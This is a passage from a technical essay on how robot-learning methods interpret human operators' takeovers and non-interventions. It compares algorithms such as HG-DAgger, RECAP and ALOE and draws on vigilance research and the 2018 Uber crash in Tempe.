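$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\qquad Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The policy chooses actions by $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both updates estimate future value with $Q_{\text{task}}$, which excludes the bonus. Suppose that lifting a jammed gear has a task value of 0.3, the bonus is $b=0.5$, and $\gamma=0.9$. With a single value function, the lift would be worth 0.8 and the jam that led to it 0.72. If lowering the gear properly was worth 0.6, the robot would then prefer to jam it. With two value functions, the lift still scores 0.8, but the jam scores 0.27.

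In simulation, the version with a single value function got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than competing methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. The improved policy put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, whereas the best competing method never did. These results support treating corrections as hints, but they don't show that modeling the operator improves what a robot learns from non-intervention, because Q-OIL learns nothing from non-intervention beyond the task reward.

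### When the operator model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a wrong model of the operator adds its own error. Suppose the prior chance of a fault is 10%, and an engineer assumes the operator detects faults with probability 0.9 when the real value is 0.4. The engineer will put the chance of a fault in a quiet stretch at 1.1%, when it is really 6.25%, nearly six times as high. Ignoring the quiet stretch would have left the estimate at 10%, which is too high by a factor of only 1.6. Collecting more quiet stretches makes the engineer more confident without correcting the assumption.

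The methods with fixed readings have this problem too, since EIL in effect assumes a detection probability of 1. With an explicit model, people can at least see and question the assumption, and an engineer who is unsure of the detection probability can choose a low value. Assuming 0.2 in this example gives an estimate of 8.2%, which errs toward caution.

A model that predicts every takeover rate correctly can still be wrong about why operators did nothing, because the log records only the faults they acted on. One operator might look at the robot 40% of the time and stop every fault they see. Another might watch constantly and consider only 40% of the faults worth stopping. Both stop 40% of the faults, but the first would have objected to the rest, while the second saw them and chose not to intervene. The robot should therefore learn to avoid all the faults under the first operator, but fewer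 of them under the second.

An operator's behavior can sometimes show whether they are tolerant or distracted. If faults vary in severity, the tolerant operator should catch nearly all the worst ones, while the distracted operator should still miss 60% of them. This test requires a log with enough severe faults, someone other than the operator to judge their severity, and an operator whose attention doesn't depend on severity. The last condition often fails, because a loud crash makes people look up. Later methods for learning from delayed takeovers model the delay explicitly, and designers of recommendation systems estimate the chance that a user saw an item before treating the lack of a click as a rejection. Both need information about attention that the choice itself doesn't provide. I-SABL also needed outside information, since it could learn what a trainer's silence meant only from moves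 already known to be right or wrong. For a robot, the equivalent would be to plant faults of known severity and record which ones the operator stops.

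## Learning from corrections and outcomes, and ignoring non-intervention

An engineer who cannot estimate the detection probability can still use a takeover log by leaving the periods without intervention unlabeled. The robot learns from corrections what to do in difficult states, and the engineer evaluates everything else by separately checking whether the task succeeded. If the gear arm scrapes the board at 4:00 while the operator looks at a phone, the lack of a takeover does not count as approval.

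### Training only on what the human did

Kelly and colleagues gave the strictest version of this rule. HG-DAgger starts from demonstrations, adds the operator's actions during each takeover, and adds none of the robot's own. If $D_H$ is the resulting set of human steps, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_H}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),a)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. An unchallenged step does not appear in this objective at all. That differs from RLIF's reward of zero, which can leave an uninterrupted action with the best possible score.

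The rule is based on the assumption that people give better examples when they have sole control for a while. HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, above which the policy may be unsafe. The method is still a common baseline, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests against it on a real robot arm.

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used a more selective version to prepare policies for a fleet of up to 96 two-armed robots. Their policy plans 30 actions, or one second of motion, at a time. A one-second chunk starting at step $t$ enters training only if

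$$\prod_{k=t}^{t+29} m_k = 1,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if a human supplied action $k$ and 0 otherwise. A 12-second correction has 360 steps at this rate, and 331 of them can start a full chunk. The software skips the first few, when the operator may still be hesitating, and uses no corrections from failed episodes. It also drops the samples that the policy fits worst, although the researchers concede that a poor fit doesn't prove the human was wrong.

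With corrections pooled from several robots, average success on five tasks rose from 36.3% to 81.0%. With corrections from a single robot, success fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on assembling a stool and from 15.8% to 0.8% on a phone-charging task. The researchers suspect that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The forgetting that worried Mandlekar and colleagues could also have contributed, because these updates trained the policy to imitate only corrections.

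### Letting the outcome judge the robot's steps

Spencer and colleagues objected to HG-DAgger because a robot can copy every recovery perfectly and still need rescuing on every run. Learning from outcomes can address this problem. In their two-state example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a run that starts with a right turn takes 100 steps, and a run that starts with a left turn takes 180 because of the rescue. The total rewards are −100 and −180, so once the robot has tried both turns, it learns to turn right, even though nobody has labeled the left turn as bad.

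*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses an image classifier to judge whether the robot has succeeded. For each task, the researchers collected about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. The robot receives a positive reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks. A step therefore normally receives zero reward whether or not it prompts a human to take over, and the system rates it by how soon success follows.

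HIL-SERL still gives corrections a special role. It stores them both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and draws half of each training batch from each store. The resulting policies succeeded in every test trial across 12 individual tasks, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation, usually HG-DAgger with a comparable number of episodes and interventions, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. The average time per task was 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Without corrections, the same kind of learning from outcomes never succeeded in fitting a car dashboard panel, even with 200 demonstrations.

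Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, use a more elaborate label in RECAP, the method behind $\pi^*_{0.6}$. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, and the rewards are

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful episode}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed one}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

A value function $V$ learns to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The software then estimates the advantage of an action from the next 50 steps:

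$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(s_{t+50})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose the gear arm is expected to need 400 more steps. If it is expected to need only 340 after the next 50, the advantage is $-50-340+400=10$. If it has pushed the gear about and is still expected to need 400, the advantage is −50. RECAP marks an action as positive when its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40% of the data from each new round qualifies. Most steps that nobody objected to can therefore be marked negative. The policy trains on both positive and negative actions, with the mark as an extra input, and engineers then run it with that input set to "positive".

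Amin and colleagues justify marking every human correction as positive by assuming that experts correct well, but also say that experts cannot guarantee consistent interventions or improve subtle qualities such as speed. In their shirt-folding experiments, the robot improved without corrections. Two rounds of 300 autonomous runs raised the number of garments folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, where the collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 runs brought the success rate to 97%.

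*Learning from Fleet Experience* also switched to outcomes after preparing its policies with corrections. Operators reset the scene and marked each episode as a success or a failure, but gave no further corrections. The method, FERT, copies the robot's actions from successful episodes. It doesn't copy failed episodes, but takes about three seconds of video from near the end of each one, searches the successful episodes for similar moments, and trains on those moments more often. The average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

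The search made a large difference in a phone-packaging test with 16 robots. FERT reached 86.7%, but copying successful episodes uniformly reached only 64.2%, below the policy's starting 79.2%. An outcome label for a whole run doesn't separate its good steps from its mediocre ones. FERT also beat the researchers' version of RECAP on all five tasks, but the two methods didn't have equal data. For phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new episodes and a single round of improvement, while a 96-robot FERT run recorded 9,834 episodes.

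In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) store all the human and robot steps and use the same form of reward as RECAP. They argue that a value function fitted to past returns reflects a mixture of old policies and human control, so its estimates can be wrong for the current policy. ALOE instead learns an action-value function that scores a sequence of 50 actions by assuming the current policy acts afterward. Training imitates the stored actions with weight $e^{A/0.5}$, within limits, where $A$ is the advantage, so an advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of 2.7 and an advantage of −0.5 gives 0.37. On a phone-assembly task, ALOE succeeded in 95% of 60 trials, compared with 70% for a version of RECAP and 55% for imitating only successful data.

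| Method | Label on an unchallenged step | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | None | – |
| HIL-SERL | Reward of 0 before success | Image classifier |
| RECAP | Reward of −1, then a positive or negative mark | Human verdict on the episode and a value function |
| FERT | Copied if the episode succeeded, otherwise not | Human verdict on the episode |
| ALOE | Reward of −1, then an imitation weight | Task outcome, takeovers and an action-value function |

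### How the operator's judgment gets back in

One way to test whether a method ignores non-intervention is to keep the robot's motion the same and change the operator. For example, an arm might tilt a gear badly but straighten it three seconds later if left alone. A patient operator would wait, while a strict one would take over. If inaction carries no label, the method should treat the tilt the same way in both cases.

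HG-DAgger passes this test, although the strict operator adds a correction to the data. Either way, HIL-SERL gives the tilt a reward of zero and RECAP gives it −1. Their later scores may differ, because a correction can lead to success earlier or later than the robot's own recovery would have.

ALOE does not pass. When an operator takes over because of unsafe behavior or failure, the software ends the robot's segment there and labels it a failure. The tilt then leads to the penalty $-C_{\text{fail}}$ under the strict operator but not under the patient one. Yang and colleagues set $C_{\text{fail}}$ to the average length of a run, which for phone assembly would be about 2,400 steps (80 seconds at 30 steps per second). With their discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary per-step penalties add up to only 100, even over an endless run. Unless the software rescales these numbers, avoiding a takeover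 matters far more than saving time. In this respect ALOE resembles RLIF with a task reward and a time penalty added.

There is a good reason, however, to end the segment when the operator intervenes. If the episode continues through the correction, the robot's earlier mistake gets some of the credit for it, as in PVP. A jam that the operator clears in 20 seconds is then penalized only for the delay, and a quick enough rescue leaves almost no penalty. This also weakens the outcome-based reply to Spencer and colleagues. Luo and colleagues advise HIL-SERL's operators against repeatedly carrying the task to success through long interventions, because this inflates the learned values, especially early in training. An engineer therefore has to choose between overvaluing the robot's actions because of human help and letting the operator's threshold for intervening decide which actions count as failures.

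Filtering by success can also make the training data depend on the operator's judgment again. The imitation baseline in the ALOE experiments copies only successful data from the shared store. If a takeover marks the preceding segment as a failure, that segment is removed, while a similar one that the operator let pass can be kept and copied. This is close to what Sirius does. The filter matters less when training uses only corrections, as in the first stage of the fleet study or in Tang and Zhi's system. There it affects which human actions are kept, and a fault that the operator missed may cause a run to fail, so that some good corrections are discarded with it.

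FERT avoids the problem because nobody makes corrective takeovers while it collects data, so there is no inaction to interpret. It still depends on the operators' judgment, but they give an explicit verdict on every episode.

### What outcome labels cost and miss

Producing these verdicts by hand is a lot of work. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours without the lunch break, so its 9,834 episodes ended at an average rate of one every 2.5 seconds across the site. A classifier removes most of that work but makes mistakes. HIL-SERL's classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but each attempt contains many images, so even a small error rate adds up. If a classifier wrongly reported success on 1% of images, with independent errors, 63% of failed attempts with 100 images would contain at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but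 a robot that learns from this reward may learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels as success. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples to correct such errors when necessary.

Some outcomes are hard to check. In *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues use the example of a robot washing a cup. Finishing the washing motions doesn't prove that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own test.

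Outcome labels also miss much of how a robot does a task unless the definition of success includes it. Yang and colleagues count it as a failure if the robot repeatedly shakes a garment or squeezes neighboring objects while grasping. Under the fleet study's test rules, a robot fails if it moves a vase more than 2 cm. Such rules cover only the faults someone anticipated, and a person checking them must watch the whole run, not just its result. A penalty for every step also favors haste. A car that brakes late and hard can arrive sooner than one that slows gently, so it would get a better label based on arrival and travel time, regardless of how the ride felt to the passenger.

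Near misses are the most serious gap. If one near miss in 100 ends in damage, a hundred near misses produce about one failure label, while an operator who interrupts only one in five of them produces 20 warnings. A robot can learn to fold shirts from its failures alone, because they are frequent and do little harm. Where accidents are rare and serious, ignoring when the operator stepped in discards most of the available evidence about danger.

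## Whether non-intervention shows approval or only tolerance

Suppose the gear arm's operator never looks away, sees every scrape and can take over at once. When the operator doesn't intervene, it is by choice, but the engineer still has to work out whether that choice shows approval or only tolerance.

At 4:00 the arm carries a gear to its shaft along a wide curve, brushing the board. The operator may approve, meaning they would choose this motion over the alternatives. They may be indifferent, because any route that gets the gear there will do. They may tolerate the scrape as too small to justify interrupting, or they may be waiting to see whether the arm lifts clear by itself. Or they may want to stop it, but not enough to pick up the controller (MILE represents this reluctance with its effort cost). The log is the same in all five cases. The robot should keep the motion if the operator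 approves or is indifferent, and improve it otherwise.

### A threshold gives an inequality

Let $c(b)$ be how bad behavior $b$ looks to the operator, and let $\tau$ be the operator's tolerance threshold. A perfectly consistent operator takes over whenever $c(b)>\tau$, so non-intervention implies only that

$$c(b)\le\tau.$$

Suppose three ways of carrying the gear have costs of 1, 4 and 7, and the operator intervenes when the cost exceeds 5. The operator stops the third and lets the first two pass. A thousand more runs would produce the same pattern, so we can never learn from the log that the first is better than the second. A more lenient operator with a threshold of 8 would let all three pass, and we could not tell any of them apart. This fits the poor results of the most lenient operators in EIL's threshold sweep.

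The threshold also depends on both the operator's tolerance and the effort of taking over. An operator who tolerates a cost of 3, but will accept another 2 to avoid taking over, behaves the same as one who tolerates a cost of 5 and finds taking over effortless.

A less consistent operator reveals more about how the behaviors rank. If the threshold varies from run to run around 5, with a standard deviation of 2, the operator takes over in about 2%, 31% and 84% of runs of the three behaviors, so an engineer could rank them after enough runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the operator takes over in only about 2% of runs of the behavior with a cost of 4 and practically never for the one with a cost of 1. An engineer would need about a hundred runs of each to see even two takeovers that distinguish them.

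### Pooling strict and lenient operators

Different operators have different thresholds, and pooling their logs has a similar effect. Suppose three operators with thresholds of 2, 5 and 8 each supervise a third of the runs of every behavior:

| Cost of the behavior | Who takes over | Pooled takeover rate | What EIL learns | Average RLIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0 | Good enough | 0 |
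| 4 | The strict operator | 1/3 | Good enough | −0.33 |
| 7 | The strict and middle operators | 2/3 | Bad | −0.67 |

All three behaviors can be ranked from the pooled rates, but not from any single operator's log. RLIF can use that ranking, because an action that more operators object to gets a lower average reward. EIL in effect follows the majority, so it accepts the behavior with a cost of 4, and the strict operator has to keep interrupting.

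The ranking depends on every operator seeing a similar mix of behavior. Suppose only two operators are working, a strict one who stops both behaviors and a lenient one who stops neither. The strict operator supervises 90 of 100 runs of the better behavior (cost 4) and 10 of 100 runs of the worse one (cost 7), and the lenient operator supervises the rest. The takeover rates are then 90% for the better behavior and 10% for the worse one, so the worse one looks much better. Recording who was on duty would reveal the problem but wouldn't restore the ranking, since neither operator treats the two behaviors differently.

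### What trainers mean when they give no feedback

Experiments with reward and punishment buttons offer more direct evidence about inaction, because a trainer who approves can say so. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, extended the earlier work on the animated dog that learns to chase rats. They describe a trainer by two habits: $\mu^+$ is the probability of giving no feedback after an action the trainer considers correct, and $\mu^-$ is the same probability after one the trainer considers wrong. If the trainer misjudges a share $\epsilon$ of actions, one silence multiplies the odds that the action was correct by

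$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\mu^+ +\epsilon\mu^-}{\epsilon\mu^+ +(1-\epsilon)\mu^-}.$$

If a trainer usually punishes mistakes and seldom praises, with $\mu^+=0.9$, $\mu^-=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, each silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by about six. For a trainer with the opposite habits, each silence divides those odds by the same factor.

The researchers tested how misreading silence affects learning, using simulated trainers who taught one of 192 possible behaviors on a 15-by-15 grid. The trainer who mainly punished mistakes is the closest match to a robot operator. A learner that knew this trainer's habits identified the intended behavior after 51 steps on average. I-SABL, which had to infer the habits, took 76 steps, and a learner that ignored silence took 191. A learner that misread silence by assuming the opposite habits did worse than the one that ignored it, failing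 in most runs.

Real trainers' habits differed between groups. The 227 cases from the original experiments were training sessions by 105 volunteers, many recruited through dog-training groups. In 55% of those sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, only 11% of 519 sessions followed that pattern, and in 86% the trainer usually responded to both correct and wrong moves. Replacing the picture of the dog with a robot made no significant difference. An engineer therefore can't safely assume that silence means the same thing from one group of people as from another.

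Some trainers also changed their habits midway, in about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study. One participant let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, then punished the same mistakes later. Loftin and colleagues' model assumes that each trainer's habits stay fixed. It also allows only one correct action in each situation, so I-SABL can learn whether a trainer's silence means an action was right or wrong, but not whether the trainer thought it was good or just good enough.

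### Standards that depend on the learner's skill

People may judge an action partly by what they expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow detour. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

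| The dog's earlier behavior | Mean rating of the detour's first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green squares) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (took the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe path) | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step therefore earned mild praise from people who had seen worse and criticism from those who had seen the same or better. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of an action,

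$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where higher values are better and $V^\pi(s)$ is what the learner's usual behavior is worth. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe path 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright one and −4 for the good one. The signs fit the ratings for the bad and good dogs. But the model predicts no feedback for a dog that repeats its usual detour, and workers criticized it. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

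If feedback follows advantage, giving none means the action was about as good as usual. That would explain why trainers praise less as a learner improves, even though they still like what it does. It would also mean that trainers can stay silent after a mediocre action because they expected no better. The researchers' algorithm, COACH, leaves the policy unchanged when nobody responds, so it avoids misreading silence but learns nothing from it.

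Supervisors of a real robot arm showed a similar pattern when Wang and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger robot. People failed to correct 11.3% of the weaker robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the stronger one's. They also corrected 9.8% of the stronger robot's planned successes and 2.0% of the weaker one's. Participants believed that successful trials would earn them more money, so few can have been content with a piece in the wrong hole. They probably missed many of the corrections because they waited too long.

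An operator may tolerate more from the robot in early rounds of training, when it is weak, than in later ones. Methods that keep data from every round and give all stretches without intervention the same label would then preserve habits that the operator would no longer accept.

### Operators who deliberately wait

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied waiting more directly. They had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. They had recorded the robot's motion in advance and built a failure into each mission, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage, so everyone saw the same behavior until they intervened. Each person could intervene only once per mission, by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers timed each intervention relative to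 a baseline set 10 seconds after the robot became stuck at the planned failure point.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, and their timing varied less. The novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or was revisiting an area. The more experienced participants intervened closer to the failure point, and some said they had deliberately given the robot time. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant who had intervened to save time thought afterward that the robot might have corrected itself.

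These operators noticed trouble seconds before they intervened, and a fixed pre-takeover window could miss most of that delay. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' robot, a wait of 10 to 20 seconds covers 75 to 150 steps, but their window is only 15 steps long. Sirius would train the policy to copy the steps before that window as ordinary robot behavior.

Waiting can be reasonable supervision. Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation forward from each intervention and found that novices' waypoints led the robot to explore no more of the tunnels, on average, than it would have explored alone. Waypoints from intermediate and experienced participants did increase exploration. An expert's inaction may therefore reflect a good prediction that the robot will recover, even though it is poor evidence that the robot's current behavior is worth copying.

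In one mission, the robot never got stuck but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, so people can leave an inefficient choice uncorrected even when the map shows it.

The comparison between groups is tentative because only five participants were experienced, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's four missions as independent. Allowing only one intervention also gives people a reason to save it. Experienced people respond to visible stalling too, since the pattern that Teegavarapu and colleagues found held for all of their experienced participants.

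### Rules, approval buttons and ratings

Engineers can make inaction easier to interpret by agreeing on takeover rules in advance. For example, the gear operator might take over whenever a gear touches the board, or whenever the arm makes no progress for five seconds. Shared rules make operators' thresholds more alike, and engineers can use a time limit to estimate how far back the trouble probably began. But a period without intervention still shows only that the robot didn't break a rule. If the rules were strict enough to catch every minor fault, operators would interrupt the robot so often that it would have little chance to practice.

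The instructions also have to be clear. Under the approval instruction that backfired in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, teachers were to criticize Pac-Man whenever he "could have done better" and could stay silent when his play was "reasonably good". Many moves fit both descriptions. Telling the other group that silence would count as criticism lowered the learner's average score on the harder board by only 3 points. Fatigue alone can't explain the approval instruction's poor results, because teachers in both groups had already worked under the open-ended instructions.

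*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) summarizes this experiment as showing that a learner must interpret silence according to the instructions, but counting silence as approval worked better under either instruction. An engineer should therefore test a takeover rule on recorded runs before relying on it.

An approval button would let the operator endorse good behavior explicitly, and the engineer could then leave periods without operator input unlabeled. But the button adds work, and people make mistakes with buttons. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of their volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong, and 3.4% of the paid workers' feedback in one study. If operators press the button less as the robot improves, as trainers tend to do, the engineer can't treat a missing approval as criticism.

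Rating a random sample of the quiet stretches on the cost scale looks more promising. The nine quiet minutes in the gear log contain 108 five-second clips, and watching 20 of them takes less than two minutes. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.45. That is small enough to distinguish a robot whose unchallenged behavior averages 1 on the scale from one whose behavior averages 4. With a threshold of 5, the takeover log cannot be used to distinguish them.

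The workers' ratings of the virtual dog suggest that a person who has just watched a bad robot may rate a mediocre clip generously. The engineer should therefore mix clips from old and new policies, hide which is which, and include a few reference clips in every session to check whether the rater's standard has shifted.

### Measuring the difference

Ratings show how much the operator likes a behavior, but not why the operator let it continue. To find out, a researcher could replay quiet stretches in a simulator and change one condition at a time. The operator would compare the recorded motion with an equally successful alternative that has no visible fault. In another test, pressing a single button would hand control to a reliable recovery program, which removes the effort of taking over. In a third, the fault would continue at the same severity instead of ending when it did. The five reasons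 for inaction predict different responses:

| Reason for doing nothing | Recorded motion or clean alternative | Takeover without effort | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Prefers the recorded motion | Does nothing | No fault to continue |
| Indifference | Has no preference | Does nothing | No fault to continue |
| Tolerance | Prefers the alternative | Does nothing | Does nothing |
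| Waiting | Prefers the alternative | Does nothing at first | Takes over |
| Reluctance to spend effort | Prefers the alternative | Takes over | Does nothing |

Jiang and colleagues' prerecorded missions would suit such a test because every operator sees the same motion up to the takeover. Each operator would need to see many clips, since the reasons for not intervening can overlap and a person may respond differently each time. An engineer who only needs to know which behavior to keep could compare the recorded motion with just a clean alternative. If operators consistently prefer the alternative, the recorded motion needs improvement, whatever their reason for not intervening.

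## Whether the operator was watching

Even an operator with firm, well-understood standards can't judge behavior they didn't see. People monitor less well the longer they watch and the more reliable a machine seems. So as a robot improves and its log fills with non-interventions, each one can become weaker evidence of approval.

Suppose training cuts the share of faulty stretches from 10% to 2%, while the operator, with less and less to do, becomes less attentive (the numbers are invented):

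| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches with a fault | 10% | 2% |
| Detection probability | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Stretches with a takeover | 9% | 0.6% |
| Stretches with a missed fault | 1% | 1.4% |

Takeovers become 15 times rarer, but faults become only five times rarer, and more faults now pass without a takeover than before. An engineer who still assumes a detection probability of 0.9 would infer a fault rate of 0.67% from the new takeover rate and expect missed faults in about 0.07% of stretches. The actual rate of missed faults is 21 times as high. In this example, missed faults increase whenever the detection probability falls below 0.5.

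The damage to training depends on whether the later faults resemble the earlier ones. With 1,000 stretches from each policy, the operator catches 96 of 120 faults. If all 120 are the same mistake, EIL still learns that it is bad. But training has presumably removed the mistakes that the operator used to catch, so the 20 later faults may well be of a new kind. The operator misses 14 of those, and EIL would learn to accept them.

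### How detection declines during a watch

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of this problem in 1948, after a request from the Royal Air Force. People watched a pointer move in steps around a clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

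Later experiments found declines of a similar size. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement* and show results from three laboratories where about 30 targets appeared per hour. Detection fell from around 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. All of these declines are smaller than the one in the example. If detection there had fallen only to 75%, missed faults would have halved to 0.5%, so a long watch alone probably wouldn't cancel out the robot's progress.

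Detection can decline for several reasons. Watchers may demand stronger evidence before they respond, they may get worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may stop paying attention for a while. Signal detection theory describes these possibilities with a simple model. Let every stretch give the operator an impression of how bad it is, which varies randomly around a mean $m$ with a standard deviation of 1. The operator takes over if the impression exceeds a criterion $k$, so

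$$P(\text{takeover})=\Phi(m-k),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function that MILE also uses. Suppose $m$ is 0 for a good stretch, 3 for an ordinary fault and 5 for a severe one, and an alert operator uses $k=2$:

| Operator | Ordinary faults caught | Severe faults caught | Good stretches interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 84% | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| Stricter about evidence ($k=3$) | 50% | 98% | 0.1% |
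| Less able to tell faults apart ($m$ falls by a third) | 50% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Not attending 40% of the time | 50% | 60% | 1.4% |

The last three operators catch ordinary faults equally often. They differ mainly in how many severe faults they miss, like the tolerant and distracted operators in the earlier example.

Researchers still disagree about the mix of causes. Studies have often found that people demand stronger evidence as time passes. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that in most conditions people also became less able to distinguish targets, but Klein and Feltmate warn that some of these results may be artifacts. If watchers already make almost no false reports, a stricter criterion lowers their correct reports without visibly lowering the false ones, which looks like a loss of ability. A takeover log with few needless takeovers has the same problem. A 2021 experiment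 varied the strength of the signals to avoid this problem and found evidence of all three causes.

### Reliable machines and complacent operators

Automation complacency depends more on how reliable the machine has been than on how long the operator has been watching. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), defines complacency as insufficient attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system seldom fails. The definition draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey.

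Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. Among people who also had other tasks, those monitoring the constant kind were substantially worse at noticing failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the kind of automation made no difference. A learning robot's policy stays the same between rounds of training, which is closer to the condition that produced complacency. The results also suggest that engineers shouldn't give the operator other work.

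Those experiments included repeated failures. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave people just one failure in a 30-minute session, which is closer to supervising a nearly finished robot. More people caught the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, both on a simple task and on a complex one combined with other tasks. People who had only the complex task were equally likely to catch it in both periods.

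The complexity of the work may therefore affect how quickly attention fades. Darr's thesis experiment, in which 68 university students did a monitoring task and an inspection task, similarly suggested that complexity may lower the number of targets people catch while also reducing the decline over time. Supervising a robot arm through several cameras is much more complex than watching a clock hand.

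It is unclear how well the laboratory numbers apply to such work. To measure detection reliably, experimenters have sometimes designed tasks that produce more false reports, or asked people to rate their confidence after every response. Real monitoring has neither feature, and Klein and Feltmate advise caution in generalizing from these tasks. Robot operators can also intervene, which breaks the monotony while the policy is still poor. Some robot faults, such as a gear that falls on the floor, stay visible until someone notices them, and an influential 1971 review concluded that detection doesn't decline for signals that remain visible. But an operator who misses a brief fault, such as a scrape lasting half a second, has no second chance to notice it.

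Researchers have found the vigilance decrement in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the detection of network intrusions. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control and aviation accidents. It also named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two earlier car crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The effect seems to go in the same direction in real work, even if its size differs.

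### Twenty-six seconds on Mill Avenue

On March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and the operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes. According to the NTSB, the operator spent 34% of that time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip.

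Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue, during the car's first lap of the test route. A takeover log would show those 26.5 seconds as normal autonomous driving, and EIL would label them good enough, even though the operator could not have judged any of them.

The rest of the log would also look reassuring. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was disengaging. The operator took control 3 seconds later, noted the event on a tablet and switched the system back on. She left it in control until 0.02 seconds before the impact. By then she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her employer had never disciplined her.

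The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. When it identified an emergency, it delayed its response for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over. It sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time.

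The investigators called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It was also deliberate, and the streaming had started before the car reached a public road, so a gradual decline in attention during the drive can't explain it. An engineer modeling non-intervention should allow for operators who never start watching as well as those who tire.

Each Uber car had a camera facing the operator, so the company could have found unattended driving in its recordings. Supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, their reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

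### Where operators look

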